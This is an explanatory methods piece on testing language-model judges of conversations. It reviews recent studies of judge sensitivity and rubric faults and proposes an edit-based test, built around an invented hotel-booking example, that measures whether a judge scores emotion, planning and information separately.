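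In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote two replies for each of 493 combinations of conversation and rubric item, one to satisfy the item and one to violate it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the right verdict on both replies in 37.7% of cases, the same verdict on both in 44.4%, and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. Chen and colleagues' formula for R counts any change of verdict, so it would give this judge a sensitivity of 56%. A test should count only changes in the right direction, which would give 37.7%.

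*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about a reference document. In each pair, one conversation is sound and the other has one flaw in one turn. To get credit, the judge has to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw from a list of seven. Weak judges tended to call every flaw "evasion", and the weakest used that label 42 percentage points too often. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used every label about as often as it should have. None of the seven flaws concerns emotion, but one of them, failing to ask what an ambiguous question means, comes close to planning.

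A faulty rubric can also cause a judge to put a problem under the wrong heading. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the judge built into a real agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge's rubric had headings for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, but none suited to problems with the basket or with confirming the order. The judge's written notes described such problems in 114 conversations, and in 113 of these it marked the agent down for tone of voice.

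### A proposed test for conversation

None of these studies edits emotion, planning and information separately in the same conversations and records all three scores after each edit. Such a test could work as follows. The examples and numbers are invented.

Dana tells a hotel that her father is in hospital and she needs to move her booking from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent replies, "I'm sorry to hear about your father. I've moved your booking to Thursday. The front entrance is closed, so please use the door on Mill Street." The researchers make four versions of this reply, each with one edit.

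| Edit | New wording | Score that should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the acknowledgement of feeling | "Thank you for getting in touch today" replaces the first sentence | Emotion |
| Rely on something Dana can't know | "please use the door by Rosa's office" | Planning |
| Change one booking detail | "I've moved your booking to Friday" | Information |
| Reword neutrally | "Your booking is now for Thursday" | None |

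They do the same with many other conversations. A judge sees the original and each new version separately and scores each on all three dimensions. If it saw them side by side, it could find the one difference and react to that. Tang and colleagues avoided this shortcut by generating the two conversations in each pair separately.

The next table shows how often each score fell after each edit for two imaginary judges. Judge A judges each quality separately, while Judge B bases every score on one overall impression.

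| Edit | A: emotion | A: planning | A: information | B: emotion | B: planning | B: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement removed | **0.60** | 0.08 | 0.06 | **0.50** | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unknown reference | 0.09 | **0.45** | 0.12 | 0.33 | **0.35** | 0.34 |
| Booking detail changed | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.75** | 0.57 | 0.58 | **0.60** |
| Neutral rewording | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

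The bold figures on the diagonal show sensitivity. The other figures in the first three rows show leakage, where an edit to one quality lowered the score for another. B's diagonal figures are moderately good for all three dimensions, but its emotion score also falls 57% of the time when the agent gives the wrong day, even though the words of comfort are the same.

The neutral row shows how often scores fall just because the reply was edited. Shi and colleagues used a similar control when they trained on the original replies to see how much harm came from training itself. A simple summary is the diagonal figure minus the average leakage in its row. For the missing acknowledgement, the difference is 0.53 for A and 0.02 for B.

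Editing one quality at a time removes any natural link between warmth and accuracy, so B's pattern would be much clearer evidence of a halo effect than high correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The test would not show whether A agrees with people about ordinary replies, which differ in many ways at once.

The pattern across a row may also help to diagnose faults. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) inserted known defects into rubrics and measured the effect on 17 indicators of quality. A classifier given all 17 changes identified which of eight defects was present in 75.0% of cases, while a strong model that read the rubrics and named the defect directly was right in 56.7%. The classifier had an advantage because it used differences from the intact rubric, whereas the model was given only one version.

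### Edits that change more than they should

Dana's example has a flaw because a judge could reasonably lower the information score as well as the planning score. The door by Rosa's office may be the right one, but Dana can't find it. The researchers could fix this by putting the street address in a booking summary at the end of every version. Dana would then have the information, and the edit would affect only whether the agent's explanation suits what she knows.

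Other overlaps are harder to remove. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), language models edited doctors' replies to make them more empathetic. Model judges rated the edited replies as less empathetic when the instructions restricted the editing more tightly, and the paper describes a trade-off between empathy and keeping the facts intact. An edit that changes only warmth may therefore have to be small.

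People should also rate the edited pairs on all three dimensions, to show which ones really overlap. If a wrong date makes people lower their emotion score 20% of the time, perhaps because it seems careless towards someone in distress, then a judge that does so equally often isn't making an error. Leakage is how much more often the judge lowers the score than people do. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a useful way to check neutral edits. Three annotators rated 250 pairs for each of two kinds of rewording on facts, logic, completeness and overall quality.

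The researchers replace the agent's first sentence with a neutral one of the same length, because if they deleted it, a judge that prefers long replies might lower all three scores. Filler can carry meaning too. Chen and colleagues' model padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", and in 67% of the padded pairs in the first batch, most annotators thought that one version claimed more than the other. Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected such phrases cut the figure to 11%. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a general tool for testing judges, deliberately varies length as one of its neutral edits, alongside formatting and paraphrase. A conversation test could also vary length and report the result separately.

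### Deciding which version is worse

A model should not decide which edits count as harmful, because it may miss the same changes as the judges. In an early version of their study, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if the checking model labeled it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits it examined, each time noting a change but labeling it unimportant. If the researchers had kept this rule, the test would have included only strength edits that a model could already detect.

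For conversations, the right source depends on the dimension. For information, the hotel's record gives the correct date. For planning, the researchers decide what Dana knows because they write the scenario, but people should still confirm that the new wording would confuse her. For emotion, the researchers need ratings from people in Dana's position or from trained raters, and have to choose which to use where the two groups disagree.

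Dropping edits that people disagree about makes the correct answers more reliable, but it can also make one dimension easier to judge than another. If people disagree mainly about subtle planning edits, only the obvious ones remain. Researchers should therefore publish how many edits of each kind they tried and how many survived. In Chen and colleagues' study, the share of edits that survived ranged from 58% to 100% among the seven kinds of overstatement.

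### Equal difficulty across dimensions

Judge A's sensitivity is 0.75 for information and 0.45 for planning, but the gap may exist because the information edit is easier to notice. Dana asked for Thursday, and a reply that says Friday openly contradicts her. In the planning edit, the reference to Rosa's office is easier to miss. Any comparison along the diagonal therefore reflects both the judge's ability and the difficulty of the edits.

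Dividing the judge's detection rates by human detection rates gives a rough correction. Suppose people who score the same versions lower the right score for 90% of the changed dates and 60% of the unknown references. The judge's rates of 0.75 and 0.45 then become 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 and 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08.

A better design would include easy and hard edits for every dimension and compare the judge with people at each level of difficulty. A harder informational edit, based on the faults Khoury and colleagues inserted, could have the agent confirm a booking while a required detail is still missing. A harder emotional edit might keep an apology but remove the mention of Dana's father.

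Comparisons within a row avoid most of this problem because all the scores in a row reflect the same edit. The test can therefore give fairly direct evidence of whether a judge separates the three dimensions, but weaker evidence of which one it handles best.

### How many edits the test needs

The number depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. To tell a true rate of 0.60 from one of 0.45 with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) and the usual 5% significance level, the number of edits in each cell is approximately:

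n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, this gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170. Telling 0.60 from 0.50 would take about 380. Measuring small amounts of leakage also takes a large sample, about 430 to tell a rate of 0.10 from a neutral baseline of 0.05.

The originals and four edited versions of 170 conversations make 850 texts. Scoring each text three separate times gives 2,550 scores per judge, which is cheap. Preparing and checking the edits would cost far more. Chen and colleagues discarded 24% of their generated pairs before annotators saw them, and the annotators confirmed 85% of the remaining overstatements. At those rates, researchers would need about 260 attempts at each kind of edit to end up with 170.

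The formula assumes that the two cells contain unrelated conversations. Making all four edits to the same conversation allows paired comparisons, which can require fewer conversations if a judge that responds to one edit in a conversation tends to respond to the others. Ten booking edits to one conversation are not ten independent tests, because a judge that misreads the conversation could miss them all. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues calculated their confidence interval by resampling each original sentence together with all its edits.
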